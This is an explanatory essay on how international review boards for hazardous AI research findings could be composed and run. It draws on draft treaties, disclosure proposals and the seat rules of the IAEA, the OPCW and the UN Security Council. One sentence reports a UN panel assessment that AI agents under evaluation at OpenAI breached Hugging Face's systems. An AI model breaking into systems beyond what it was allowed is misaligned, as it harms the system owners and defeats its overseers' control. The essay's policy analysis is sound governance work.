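# International review boards for hazardous AI findings: who sits on them, who sees what, and whether the decisions are legitimate

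## What a need-to-know review board would decide

An international review board for hazardous AI findings would be run jointly by several states. It would decide, or advise on, whether researchers may publish dangerous results about AI and who else may read them. Older bodies do related work for nuclear, chemical and biological knowledge, but nobody has yet set one up for AI.

Suppose a laboratory finds that a few hundred dollars of computing is enough to make widely available AI models plan attacks on the control systems of water plants. The models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them privately, and their developers cannot recall them. If the laboratory publishes the finding, water companies will learn that they need to protect their equipment, and developers will learn what to train their next models against, but anyone who wants to attack a city's water supply will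 get the paper at the same time.

That example is invented, but a real case with a similar problem became public in the first week of December 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

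### Terms

A *hazardous finding* is a research result about AI, such as the laboratory's method, whose spread could help someone cause serious harm. An *information hazard*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. The term is broad, since most true information could help somebody do something bad. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, therefore narrows it to information that someone could misapply with little or no modification to pose a significant threat, with broad consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. This threshold comes from US policy on *dual-use research of concern*, which is legitimate life-science research that someone could directly misapply to cause serious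 harm. A board for AI would need a similar threshold, because without one it would have to read everything.

*Need-to-know access* is access only for people or bodies that require the information for a stated task. How much they need depends on the task. In the water case, a water company has to know which equipment to protect but doesn't need the method, while a developer who wants to train the next model to resist the method probably needs all of it. Recipients who get the same version of a finding form an *access tier*. A dozen developers might get the full paper, and water companies might get a *redacted version*, which leaves out the details that enable misuse. Everyone else would get a one-page warning or nothing.

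### The four decisions

A board that received the laboratory's paper would have to decide whether to restrict it, which details to remove, who gets the full version, and when the restriction ends. It could err towards secrecy or openness on each decision.

Whether to restrict a finding depends on whether attackers already know it. If they do, restriction leaves water companies uninformed with no security benefit and keeps outside researchers from checking the result. If they don't, publication permanently gives it to them. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that the spread of dangerous information may be irreversible, but also that restriction concentrates power and that broad access to capable AI may speed up the search for countermeasures. Irreversibility is a strong argument for a short pause while someone competent reads the paper, but a weaker argument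 for a long one, because a pause only helps until someone else finds the same thing. Two companies found the cryptographic weaknesses separately and noted that "American labs are not the only research labs," so a third might well find them too.

Atanda and colleagues offer a way to make such judgments consistent. Reviewers score the probability and the impact of misuse on five-point scales, and a matrix combines the scores to rate the project as no risk, some risk, major risk or critical risk. Low-risk work goes ahead. High-risk work may continue with limits on publishing details such as methods or data, and in rare cases the institution stops the project. The rating is only as reliable as the probability score, which for AI is often close to a guess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains part of the reason. Studying how much AI helps people with weapons tasks may break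 national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so researchers often test harmless substitute tasks, and governments classify much of the remaining data. A board would therefore start with little evidence, and each finding it withheld would leave outside researchers with less evidence for assessing the next one.

Redaction can fail because the board cuts the wrong parts. The Partnership on AI, a multistakeholder organisation that has worked on publication norms, describes a scenario in which an organisation misjudges which pieces of a project are safe to publish, and a student reverse-engineers the system from them. The board could make the same mistake in the water case, where the sentence most useful to an attacker may be the one that gives the price, because it shows that the method is within reach and worth looking for. But if the board cuts too much, developers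 cannot reproduce the attack, so they cannot tell whether their defences work.

The cryptography case was easier in this respect because a remedy already existed, and people could apply it without understanding the attack. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to find and remove several encryption methods not approved for government use. There is no comparable replacement for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

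Bare warnings can also cause problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly mixed messages in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how severe the threat was, while cryptocurrencies plunged. On Monday, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, which independent cryptographers called impractical. On Wednesday, the NSA urged an immediate speed-up of the move to post-quantum encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies. On Saturday, the companies had to explain that the two findings were unrelated. A slightly fuller redacted version might have prevented some of this, but it is hard to be sure without knowing what the missing details would have revealed.

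Choosing whom to tell is simpler in ordinary software security, where the norm is coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a bug tells the software's maker before telling the public. As the Partnership on AI points out, a harmful AI capability often has no obvious maker to tell. Anyone can claim to be working on a defence, checking those claims takes resources and invites accusations of gatekeeping, and it is hard to find the right people without revealing that there is a finding to share. In the water case, the candidates include every developer of capable open-weight models and thousands of water companies.

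Each extra recipient also makes a leak more likely. If n recipients each leak independently with probability p, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, ten recipients make a leak about 10% likely and a hundred make it about 63% likely. The 1% is illustrative, but the way the chance rises with n is a good reason to keep the top tier small. The risk of keeping it too small is that a developer outside it releases another model with the same weakness.

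The Partnership on AI lists several ways to decide when a restriction ends. Researchers can delay publication until safeguards are in place, release the work in stages, name a date in advance, wait for a triggering event such as a rival group coming close to the same result, or set a date to review the decision. In the water case, the board could not wait for the models to be fixed, because old copies stay on people's disks. It would have to watch the water companies and lift the restriction once enough of them had changed their equipment. Lifting it too early would expose the companies that were slow to change, while lifting it too late would keep researchers from building on the work and give a competitor time to launch something similar without safeguards. If the board named a date in advance, somebody would at least have to justify an extension. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their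 own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, but they have given no date for publishing their methods, and other people's systems may take much longer.

### Why a national board may not be enough

A national board would be enough for some findings. If the flaw is in a single model that runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can fix it there and the method becomes useless. But in the water case, the models are on computers everywhere, an attacker in one country can reach a plant in another, and most of the world's water companies answer to governments other than the laboratory's own. A national board would be deciding how much danger people in other countries should live with, though none of its members would be responsible for representing them.

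Something like this happened in December. The NSA briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, could then confirm that the discovery was new and valid and posed no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). EU countries, however, worried that the United States was not giving them full information about AI breakthroughs and the new risks to encryption, according to *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (Zerkalo.az, 2026), a second-hand account of Politico's reporting. That complaint is to be expected when a single government controls the finding.

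A state may also gain from withholding a finding. A government that knows of a weakness in everyone's encryption may be able to read other people's messages until they repair it, and the NSA breaks codes as well as warning about weaknesses in them. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the United States withheld these weaknesses in order to exploit them. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that it warned the public sooner than the companies had expected. But the government and the companies had been talking privately since the summer, and other governments cannot check what anyone did with the knowledge in the meantime. An international board with access to the full finding could check, or would at least know that there was something to ask about.

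There are also serious objections to such a board. It would let more people read the findings, including some who work for rival states. According to VandeHei, US intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on cracking encryption. From Washington's point of view, a board with a Chinese member would give China such work without any need to steal it. The board would probably also be slow. Atanda and colleagues complain of slow and opaque reviews of biosecurity research even within the United States.

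The weight these objections deserve depends on the finding. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of AI safety research priorities by scientists from several countries, argues that rivals can have good reason to share some safety information, as Boeing and Airbus do, because no country benefits when malicious actors gain new means of harm. That seems right for a cheap method that mostly helps criminals and terrorists. The argument is much less convincing for a flaw in encryption, where a state may well prefer that its rivals stay vulnerable. An international board would therefore have a better chance of working for findings like the water case than for the kind that turned up in December.

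### Advice, orders and legitimacy

An *advisory board* makes recommendations, but the developer or government that holds the finding decides what to do. A *binding board* can require people to submit their findings and can forbid publication. The Partnership on AI has suggested an advisory version, a pool of experts under non-disclosure agreements whom researchers could consult before deciding how to release their work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a binding version, in which high-risk organisations and researchers would have to send their results to verification authorities before publishing, perhaps with automated classifiers to speed up the check. Draft international agreements on AI also include boards.

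Advisory boards are easier to set up because no state has to give up authority. But their members still have to read the paper, so an advisory board runs the same risk of leaks as a binding one and has less control over publication. A binding board has control only within its member states' borders, and a laboratory elsewhere can publish what it likes.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes an intermediate arrangement, a panel made up of at least the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert in the field. The panel documents any decision to withhold something, and others can challenge that decision through a public correction channel while the dangerous content stays hidden. The procedure is meant to keep an exception for information hazards from becoming a cover for selective secrecy. The Partnership on AI likewise worries about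 companies that protect their intellectual property and call it responsibility.

A body can have the power to give orders without having *legitimacy*, the right to make decisions that others have reason to respect. Compliance means only that others obey. The Trump administration asked the AI companies to pause their work on the mathematics that could unlock encryption, and VandeHei reports that it is unclear whether all of them did. Even if every company had stopped, a bank in Frankfurt would have had no more reason to accept that the US government should decide what the bank may know about its own encryption. Philosophers disagree about what would supply that reason.

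### Who decides in December 2026

No international body is known to have the power to restrict a hazardous AI finding or to decide which states receive it. The United Nations has an expert body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but it publishes its work rather than sharing it on a need-to-know basis. The panel describes itself in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) as 40 independent experts from all regions. In September it published an assessment of how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Secretary-General António Guterres calling an earlier report by the panel "available to every government".

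Many people have proposed something stronger. In September the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, asked the UN Security Council for a licensing system for the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). In October about 400 researchers called for an international body to enforce safety standards (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). But licences and safety standards apply to AI systems, and a body that enforced them would not necessarily have any say over what researchers publish.

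In practice, the developers decide first. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise that, if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities". The evaluators lowered the company's score because "aim to" and "may" were vague. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House accord President Trump and six AI firms signed in September 2026 is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves".

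The government with jurisdiction over the developers comes next, which for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is the US government. The companies took their progress on encryption to the NSA and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, and consulted the government on "what to disclose and when." VandeHei writes that the NSA also scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and compares this to "a secret regulatory regime." The administration has rejected or pulled back several models and has not made clear why it keeps the practice quiet.

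## Boards proposed for AI research

Anthropic and OpenAI took their findings about encryption to government agencies, which then warned the people who had to fix the problems. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a formal version of this route, in which Congress would appoint a coordinator inside the US government. Anyone who found, for example, that a model could help a novice build a weapon would report it to the coordinator, who would pass serious reports to "defender" agencies before the public heard about them. There is no public sign that Congress created the coordinator, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order whose reporting rules the plan would have strengthened. The companies and agencies now do something similar informally.

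That plan was for one country. The most detailed plan that gives other governments a place is a draft treaty.

### The draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley, California, that thinks AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building such AI until it can be done safely. Member states would ban very large training runs, monitor most AI chips, and restrict research that makes powerful AI better or cheaper to build. The draft is unusually specific about who would decide which results fall under the research restrictions.

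An Executive Council sits at the top, initially with two members, the United States and China. It sets policy and the budget, approves inspections at short notice and appoints the Director-General, who runs a staff called the Coalition Technical Body. Both members must agree to any decision the Council takes on its own initiative, and either can veto a decision of the technical body. The Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once, and the Council can recall him or her at any time.

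The technical body's Research Controls division oversees research, and every member state sends it a representative. The division sorts restricted research into two classes. Nobody in a member state may carry out, fund, teach or publish *prohibited* research. *Controlled* research may continue, but the member state has to monitor it and make it available to the division for review. Scher and colleagues list the representatives' tasks, mostly interpreting and adjusting these classes, but give no voting rule.

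The Director-General can also change the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, which requires both members to agree. It is unclear whether one member could veto the change before it lapses, or whether the Director-General could make the same change again afterward.

This emergency power works better for training runs than for papers. If a limit on training lapses in March, the Council can restore it in April and stop the runs that haven't finished. But if a restriction on a paper lapses and the researcher publishes, no later vote can undo the publication. So when the two governments disagree about a newly restricted result, it is published after a month's delay. That may be a reasonable default, but nobody seems to have chosen it with papers in mind.

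The treaty would also not cover many hazardous findings. It restricts only research that would materially advance the world towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. A cheap way to make existing models plan attacks on water plants probably does neither. A weakness in encryption might count, but only if it threatened the treaty's monitoring equipment. The Council could widen the treaty by amendment, which requires only consensus within the Council. The other member states would receive the proposed text and an explanation but could not vote.

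### One discovery, from laboratory to division

Suppose a doctoral student is training a model to read chest X-rays and notices that a change to her training code would also cut the computing needed to train a general-purpose model by 90%. She has broken no rule, because the treaty explicitly permits work on medical diagnosis. But the treaty restricts her discovery because it would dramatically reduce the resources needed to build powerful AI. The treaty limits the number of operations used in training, so someone using her change could stay under the limit and still get a model that used to require ten times as much computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability about threefold each year. On that estimate, her change equals roughly two years of progress.

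The student would first report her discovery to a Brazilian agency. Article IX requires each member state to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punishes people who do restricted research, and runs a secure system for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries". The agency would presumably lock up her code and tell her not to talk about it. It would then share her report with Research Controls, which would almost certainly class the method as prohibited. If the method fitted none of the existing categories, the Director-General could redraw them, and the Council would have thirty days to decide whether to keep the change.

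All of this depends on the student coming forward. Scher's solo 2026 follow-up paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports an estimate that about half the innovations behind two well-known models took fewer than the equivalent of eight high-end AI chips to develop. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. If the student kept quiet, or posted her code online that evening, inspectors would have had no warning.

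She also has reasons to keep quiet. Article IX requires proportionate penalties but doesn't promise leniency to someone who reports an accident. The treaty's whistleblower protections are for people with evidence of violations or of other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction, and they probably don't cover a student reporting her own X-ray project. Scher's follow-up proposes that high-risk researchers register their plans in advance, mainly to prevent such accidents. But Scher admits that it is hard to predict what a project will turn up, and a medical-imaging student would not have been classed as high-risk.

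If the student thinks the division got it wrong, she can ask it to clarify or move the boundary, but she can't appeal, because the treaty's dispute procedure is for member states. She would have to persuade the Brazilian government to take up her case with the Council, on which Brazil has no seat.

### Who may read the report

The biggest problem arises when the report reaches Research Controls. Article VIII, which sets up the division's work, doesn't limit who inside it may see what. Every member state has a representative there, and Scher and colleagues want nearly every state to join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, has 191 parties. If 191 representatives read the student's report and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 85%.

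The representatives work for their governments, and a large part of their job is to tell those governments what they learn. So if the student reports a method to keep anyone from using it, the method might reach almost every government that would want to use it.

On a more charitable reading, the representatives could work on categories from a general description, while a few permanent staff read the details. Scher and colleagues write such limits into other parts of the draft. For instance, when the technical body examines the code and data for a training run, its staff work under supervision, with a log of who looked at what and protections against copying. The commentary also cites the "third party rule" of intelligence services, under which the recipient of a secret may not pass it on without the supplier's permission. But it cites the rule only as a precedent, and no article adopts it.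 An annex could fix this, and the draft leaves many other details to annexes.

Scher's follow-up also describes AI reviewers that would tell human inspectors only that a piece of code contains, say, a novel training algorithm, without showing them the algorithm. This could settle many routine cases if the inspectors could check that the reviewer had run and that nobody had fooled it.

An annex couldn't keep the method from Washington and Beijing, however. The draft contains several different rules on access, scattered over five articles:

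| Recipient | What the recipient may get |
|---|---|
| United States and China | Everything the technical body receives or produces, with nothing filtered out |
| States the Council selects | Sensitive information relevant to a Council debate, but no vote |
| Representatives in Research Controls | Controlled research and reports of accidental discoveries, with no stated limit |
| Other member states | Summaries of tests on AI models, if the technical body chooses to provide them |
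| Any member state, or the public | Detailed information, if the Director-General thinks this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction |

The first row has a serious justification, because the United States and China would each run their own checks on the other, and neither would trust a technical body that might be withholding something. The drawback is that the student's method goes in full to the two governments with the most chips to use it on. Each would have to trust the other not to try it in secret, and the treaty assumes they lack that kind of trust.

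The second row lets the Council grant access as a favour, since Scher and colleagues set no criteria for choosing the selected states and don't require the Council to explain a refusal. The Council acts by consensus, so presumably China could keep out US allies such as Japan, and the United States could keep out Chinese partners such as Russia. Brazil might also be excluded, even from discussion of a discovery made in Brazil.

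The last row is the only one that could help a state the Council had left out, because the Director-General could publish anything he or she decided the world needed to know. Each Council member has a veto over the technical body, but a veto is of little use once the information is out. However, a Director-General who published against a Council member's wishes might soon lose the post.

### Why the Council is so small

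Scher and colleagues write that their Council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors". They mean the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has its own statute and is older than the NPT. The two bodies are similar in that a small group of states supervises a technical staff under a Director-General. But the IAEA's board has 35 members, some designated for their nuclear expertise and others elected by region, and none of them has a veto. The IAEA also has a General Conference in which every member state votes, which the draft treaty lacks. Under the treaty, ordinary members can attend a review conference every three years and suggest amendments, which the Council is free to ignore.

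The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which the proposal also cites, are a closer model. Under those treaties, two rivals monitored each other. The Council is similar but also involves the rest of the world. Its members pay for the entire regular budget, so other countries don't have to contribute.

There is still a strong case for a tiny Council. The treaty's limits have to keep changing, because the amount of computing that is safe today may not be safe next year. A single major invention might require new limits within days. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold. Two members might agree on new limits in one phone call, but each extra government whose consent is necessary can stall, hold out for a concession or wait for an election.

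The Council's size also reflects who can make the treaty work. If the United States stopped alone, the authors think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together, the authors expect that they could bring nearly everyone else along, and without either of them the treaty would be pointless. A Council of any size would therefore have to satisfy both, and either would probably leave if it kept being outvoted. Requiring consensus also makes the limits harder to weaken, since neither government can relax them alone when its companies complain. The Council can grow, but the authors deliberately leave open who would join. They expect states with real leverage to bargain for a place.

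States without a seat could fairly object that none of this justifies excluding them. The need for speed is a reason to have few vetoes, but a council can have few vetoes and many seats. For example, thirty states could debate and vote by majority while only the United States and China could block the result, although vetoes bring errors of their own.

The argument from power is also weaker for hazardous findings than for training runs. Large training runs need chips, which a few countries control. The water-plant method needs very few chips, so it could come from anywhere. The United States and China have no special ability to contain it, and a country with badly protected water plants has at least as much at stake. Scher's follow-up leaves the make-up of the supervising body open and calls it primarily a political question.

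### A committee for each finding

Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University starts with the individual research project instead. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026), Navaie sets out how the committee of lead researcher, independent safety reviewer and outside expert would work. To withhold anything, the committee has to complete and sign a template with five parts:

1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
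2. How plausible the harm is and how bad it would be.
3. Whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the danger.
4. Which level of disclosure applies: full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, or delayed release.
5. A date or condition for reconsidering the decision.

Whoever wants a restriction has to make the full case for it, and a missing part is a reason to refuse. A public log then records the level of disclosure, the review date, the kinds of material withheld and the names of the people who signed. Outsiders can object that the restriction is too broad, that the committee wasn't independent enough, or that the review date has passed. A second committee then reviews the case, and at least half of its members must have taken no part in the first decision.

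The student in São Paulo would be much better off under this procedure, which would give her a seat on the committee, written reasons, a date and a second hearing. The draft treaty guarantees her none of these. If Research Controls existed, it could adopt the template immediately without changing anything else in the treaty.

The weak part is the outside reviewer, whom a company can replace with its internal safety team where the relevant knowledge is proprietary. The independent reviewer must be unaffiliated with the study but can work for the company, so all three members could have the same employer. Navaie closes this gap for more important work by requiring a named external reviewer and, for the most important work, a standing body that keeps minutes. But importance here depends on what the paper claims about safety, so a paper describing a cheap attack on water plants could get a lighter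 review than one claiming that a method reduces catastrophic risk. Tying the requirement to the danger of the finding would easily fix this.

The public log involves a harder trade-off. Navaie wants names in it because people reason more carefully when their reputations are at stake, which is plausible. But a foreign intelligence service could use the log as a list of people who have read the finding. Outsiders would also have to challenge the committee's account of the threat without seeing most of the evidence.

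The procedure also offers little to defenders. It gives vetted outsiders controlled access so that they can replicate the result or look for flaws in it. It doesn't mention water companies or foreign governments, so a committee could follow every step correctly and still leave the people at risk uninformed.

Nobody has yet tried these proposals on a real finding. Navaie tested a related scoring system for research practices on eight published papers, and two coders agreed fairly well on the three papers they both scored. That is some evidence that people can apply the system consistently, but the test did not examine whether a committee would make good decisions about secrecy.

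### Panels that name their members

Other recent proposals are for boards with different jobs, but they describe the membership in more detail. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a confidential panel for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. When a paper claims that an advanced model is safe but its authors can't publish the evidence, five to seven people would examine the evidence privately and publish a short statement on whether it is adequate.

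Members would serve three-year terms. They could be academics with no funding from a leading AI company in the past two years, staff of national AI safety institutes, or researchers from independent testing organisations that don't get most of their money from a single developer. Company researchers could advise but not vote. Members would have to step aside if, for example, they had co-written a paper with one of the authors in the past five years. They would read the material in a secure environment run by a partner institution, with every access logged and no local copies. The draft treaty could include those rules for Research Controls almost word for word.

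Vishwarupe and colleagues also estimate that the whole panel would spend a total of 40 to 60 hours on each paper. At that rate, a board that received a hundred findings a year would need the equivalent of two or three full-time reviewers. This is a small workload, and the main difficulty would be finding reviewers whom all the governments involved would trust.

The proposed panel doesn't solve that problem. Its partner institutions would include the British, American and Japanese safety institutes and similar bodies emerging in the EU and India, but the proposal names none in China. Each claim would go to an institution with the relevant expertise, so a claim about biological weapons would go to one equipped to assess it. Submitting authors could ask for a different institution if, for instance, the law barred them from sending data to that country. Material too dangerous even for confidential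 review would be exempt, but authors who withheld it couldn't use it to support a strong claim about safety. That is sensible for a conference, but a board for hazardous findings couldn't make the same exemption, because it would exist to review such material.

Two further proposals are mainly useful for how they protect board members from the people who appoint them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) models its board on the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons facilities. The law requires that board's members to be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. An international board could similarly cap the seats held by any one alliance. The expertise requirement would be harder to copy because, as the proposal acknowledges, people agree much less about what counts as expertise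 in large-scale AI risks.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes an independent body to judge AI companies' answers about who controls their systems and who can stop them. Its members would come from AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI. They would serve three-year terms and choose their own chair, and only a majority of the other members could remove one of them early. A Director-General with the same protection could refuse a request from Washington or Beijing and keep the job, which may make both governments reluctant to offer it.

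## Seats for states: the IAEA Board of Governors and other treaty councils

The draft treaty gives Council seats to two governments and leaves the others to negotiate for a seat. Older treaties have rules for choosing which states get seats. The IAEA, which promotes civil nuclear technology and inspects nuclear facilities to check that nobody diverts material to weapons, has about 180 member states but only 35 seats on its Board of Governors.

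### How the IAEA fills its seats

Article VI of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, sets out three steps:

1. The outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", including the production of raw materials such as uranium.
2. The Statute divides the world into eight areas: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East. If none of the ten is in an area, the outgoing Board also designates the most advanced member there.
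3. The General Conference elects 22 more members. Latin America gets five of these seats, Western Europe and Africa four each, Eastern Europe three, the Middle East and South Asia two, and the other two Asian and Pacific areas one each. Two further seats float among areas in Africa, Asia and the Pacific.

The IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025) lists the thirteen states designated for 2025–26. It doesn't separate the top ten from the regional additions, but readers can work out the split from the areas the states belong to. The top ten are the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, India, China and Japan, which cover five of the eight areas. Brazil, South Africa and Australia are the regional additions and cover the other three.

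A designated member serves for one year, and the Board can designate it again any number of times. An elected member serves for two years and can't be re-elected for the following term.

Each member has one vote. The budget needs two-thirds of those voting, and almost everything else needs a simple majority, unless the Board decides to require more. A meeting needs 24 members present, so if only 24 come and all vote, 13 can make most decisions for the whole agency.

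The designated members hold more than a third of the seats, so together they could block a budget, though they rarely agree on everything because Russia and the United States are both among them. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board's membership, quotes Belgium in 1985 defending a plan for a larger Board partly because it kept a "blocking third". Belgium thought no plan without one had any chance.

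### Who judges "most advanced"

The Statute gives no measure of advancement, so the outgoing Board decides which states qualify. If all 35 members vote, a majority is 18, and the states that already have designated seats hold 13 of the 18 votes needed. The Board must choose at least sixty days before the General Conference meets, so the members elected that year cannot take part. A state seeking a designated seat therefore has to persuade the sitting Board to drop one of its own members.

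This rarely happens. The 2025 list differs from the one in the IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2024) only in that the Netherlands replaced Belgium. The two were probably taking turns, since Dutch nuclear technology is unlikely to have overtaken Belgium's in a year. Belgium also stayed on the Board, because it was among the eleven states that the IAEA (2025) announced as newly elected in September 2025.

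Brazil and Argentina seem to have a similar arrangement. In the Board lists that Mayhew reproduces, Brazil had the designated seat in 1957 and 1973 and Argentina had it in 1963, and each time the other had an elected seat. According to Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026), Brazil won an elected seat in September 2026, so the designated seat has presumably gone back to Argentina.

The countries with the best reactors one year usually have them the next, so a stable list doesn't by itself show favouritism. But an outsider can't tell whether a state is on the list for its technology or because it was there last year. As early as 1969, the United States described the Board as having "11 de facto permanent members".

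Governments have tried several times to agree on a measure for allocating seats. In 1982 Spain proposed ranking states by nuclear generating capacity, using figures the agency had verified. In 1988 a working group tried dividing the seats by six different factors: the number of states in each area, population, nuclear power, research capability, production of source material and financial contributions. It reported "the futility of adopting any single factor". A later expert group got fair support for a list of criteria but couldn't agree on how to weight them. Any exact measure would have made some states lose their place, while all of them could go on believing they qualified if the criteria stayed vague.

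Vagueness also gives the Board some room for political judgment. In the IAEA's *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976), the General Conference asked the Board to review South Africa's seat for Africa because of apartheid. The next year the Board designated Egypt instead. The Board would find it harder to replace one of the big nuclear powers. When it designated its members for 2026–27, the *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026) called it "unacceptable" that Russia, a designated member, continued to violate another member's sovereignty. But the EU acknowledged that the decision was based on Article VI, which has no test of conduct.

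When a major power joins, the Board can also add a seat instead of deciding who should leave. As China prepared to join in 1984, the Board unanimously recommended, without discussion, raising the number of "most advanced" states from nine to ten. The change didn't formally take effect until 1990, but China took its seat in 1984. By then, African and Asian states had been asking for more elected seats for seven years.

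### An enlargement that never took effect

Those states got an agreement in 1999, when the General Conference approved an amendment that would enlarge the Board to 43 members, with 18 designated seats and 25 elected ones. It is still not in force because fewer than the required two-thirds of the agency's members have accepted it. The IAEA (2025) counted 68 of the 120 acceptances needed. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* now lists 70, after Niger and Senegal accepted.

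The number of acceptances the amendment needs also rises by two whenever three states join the agency, and has grown from 96 in 2007 to 120. Mayhew puts the recent pace at fewer than two acceptances a year. Even at two a year, and with no new members, the remaining fifty acceptances would take another 25 years.

The states with designated seats account for only part of the shortfall in acceptances. Of the thirteen designated members for 2025–26, eight have accepted the amendment and five (the United States, Russia, China, India and Australia) have not. If those five accepted, the total would still be only 75. Bangladesh, Egypt and Nigeria, three of the five states that opened the campaign for more elected seats in 1977, haven't accepted it either.

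Part of the reason may be a second condition, that the General Conference confirm, by 90% of those voting, a list that puts every member state in one of the eight areas. Israel is the hardest state to place, because Arab members refused to have it in the Middle East and South Asia area before a comprehensive peace. When Mayhew asked several governments whether a draft list existed, some said that such a list would be too sensitive to exist, and others said that there were several.

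Without the list, each area group decides whom to admit, and a state that no group admits can't stand for an elected seat. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, spent about thirty years in this position. In 2025 it announced that it would run against the Philippines for the Far East's seat, and the group admitted it after hurried negotiations. Twelve states still belong to no group.

The same gap would do more damage on a board for hazardous findings, where a seat brings access to secrets as well as a vote. A state could keep a hostile neighbour from reading the findings by blocking it from their regional group. The founders could prevent this by assigning every state to a region before the treaty opened for signature, when no state yet had a seat to protect, though they would still have to decide which region to put Israel in.

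### Chemical weapons and the Security Council

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty banning those weapons, ranks states only against others in their region. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the OPCW's Executive Council 41 members, who serve two-year terms. Africa and Asia have nine seats each, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, Eastern Europe five, and a group of Western European and other states, including the United States, ten. The last seat alternates between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean.

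Sixteen of the 41 seats normally go to the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions: five in the Western group, four in Asia, three each in Africa and Latin America, and one in Eastern Europe. The convention requires the regional groups to judge significance from internationally reported and published data, though they can also consider other regional factors. Because states are compared only within their region, an African state with a modest industry doesn't have to compete with Germany for a seat, and no world ranking is needed.

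These seats are less secure than designated seats at the IAEA. In November 2023 Russia failed to win enough votes at the OPCW's annual conference and lost its place on the Council, though it kept its designated seat on the IAEA Board. Excluding a state for bad conduct may give a council more moral authority, but it also reduces the council's contact with the government it most needs to watch.

The OPCW's voting rules are stricter too. A decision on substance needs the votes of two-thirds of all council members, or 28, so staying away has the same effect as voting no. But if a member state requests a surprise inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless 31 council members vote within twelve hours to stop it.

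The UN Charter fills seats on the Security Council by name and by election, without any measurement. It names five permanent members, today the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom, and the General Assembly elects ten more for two-year terms. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and a permanent member can block any non-procedural decision by voting against it.

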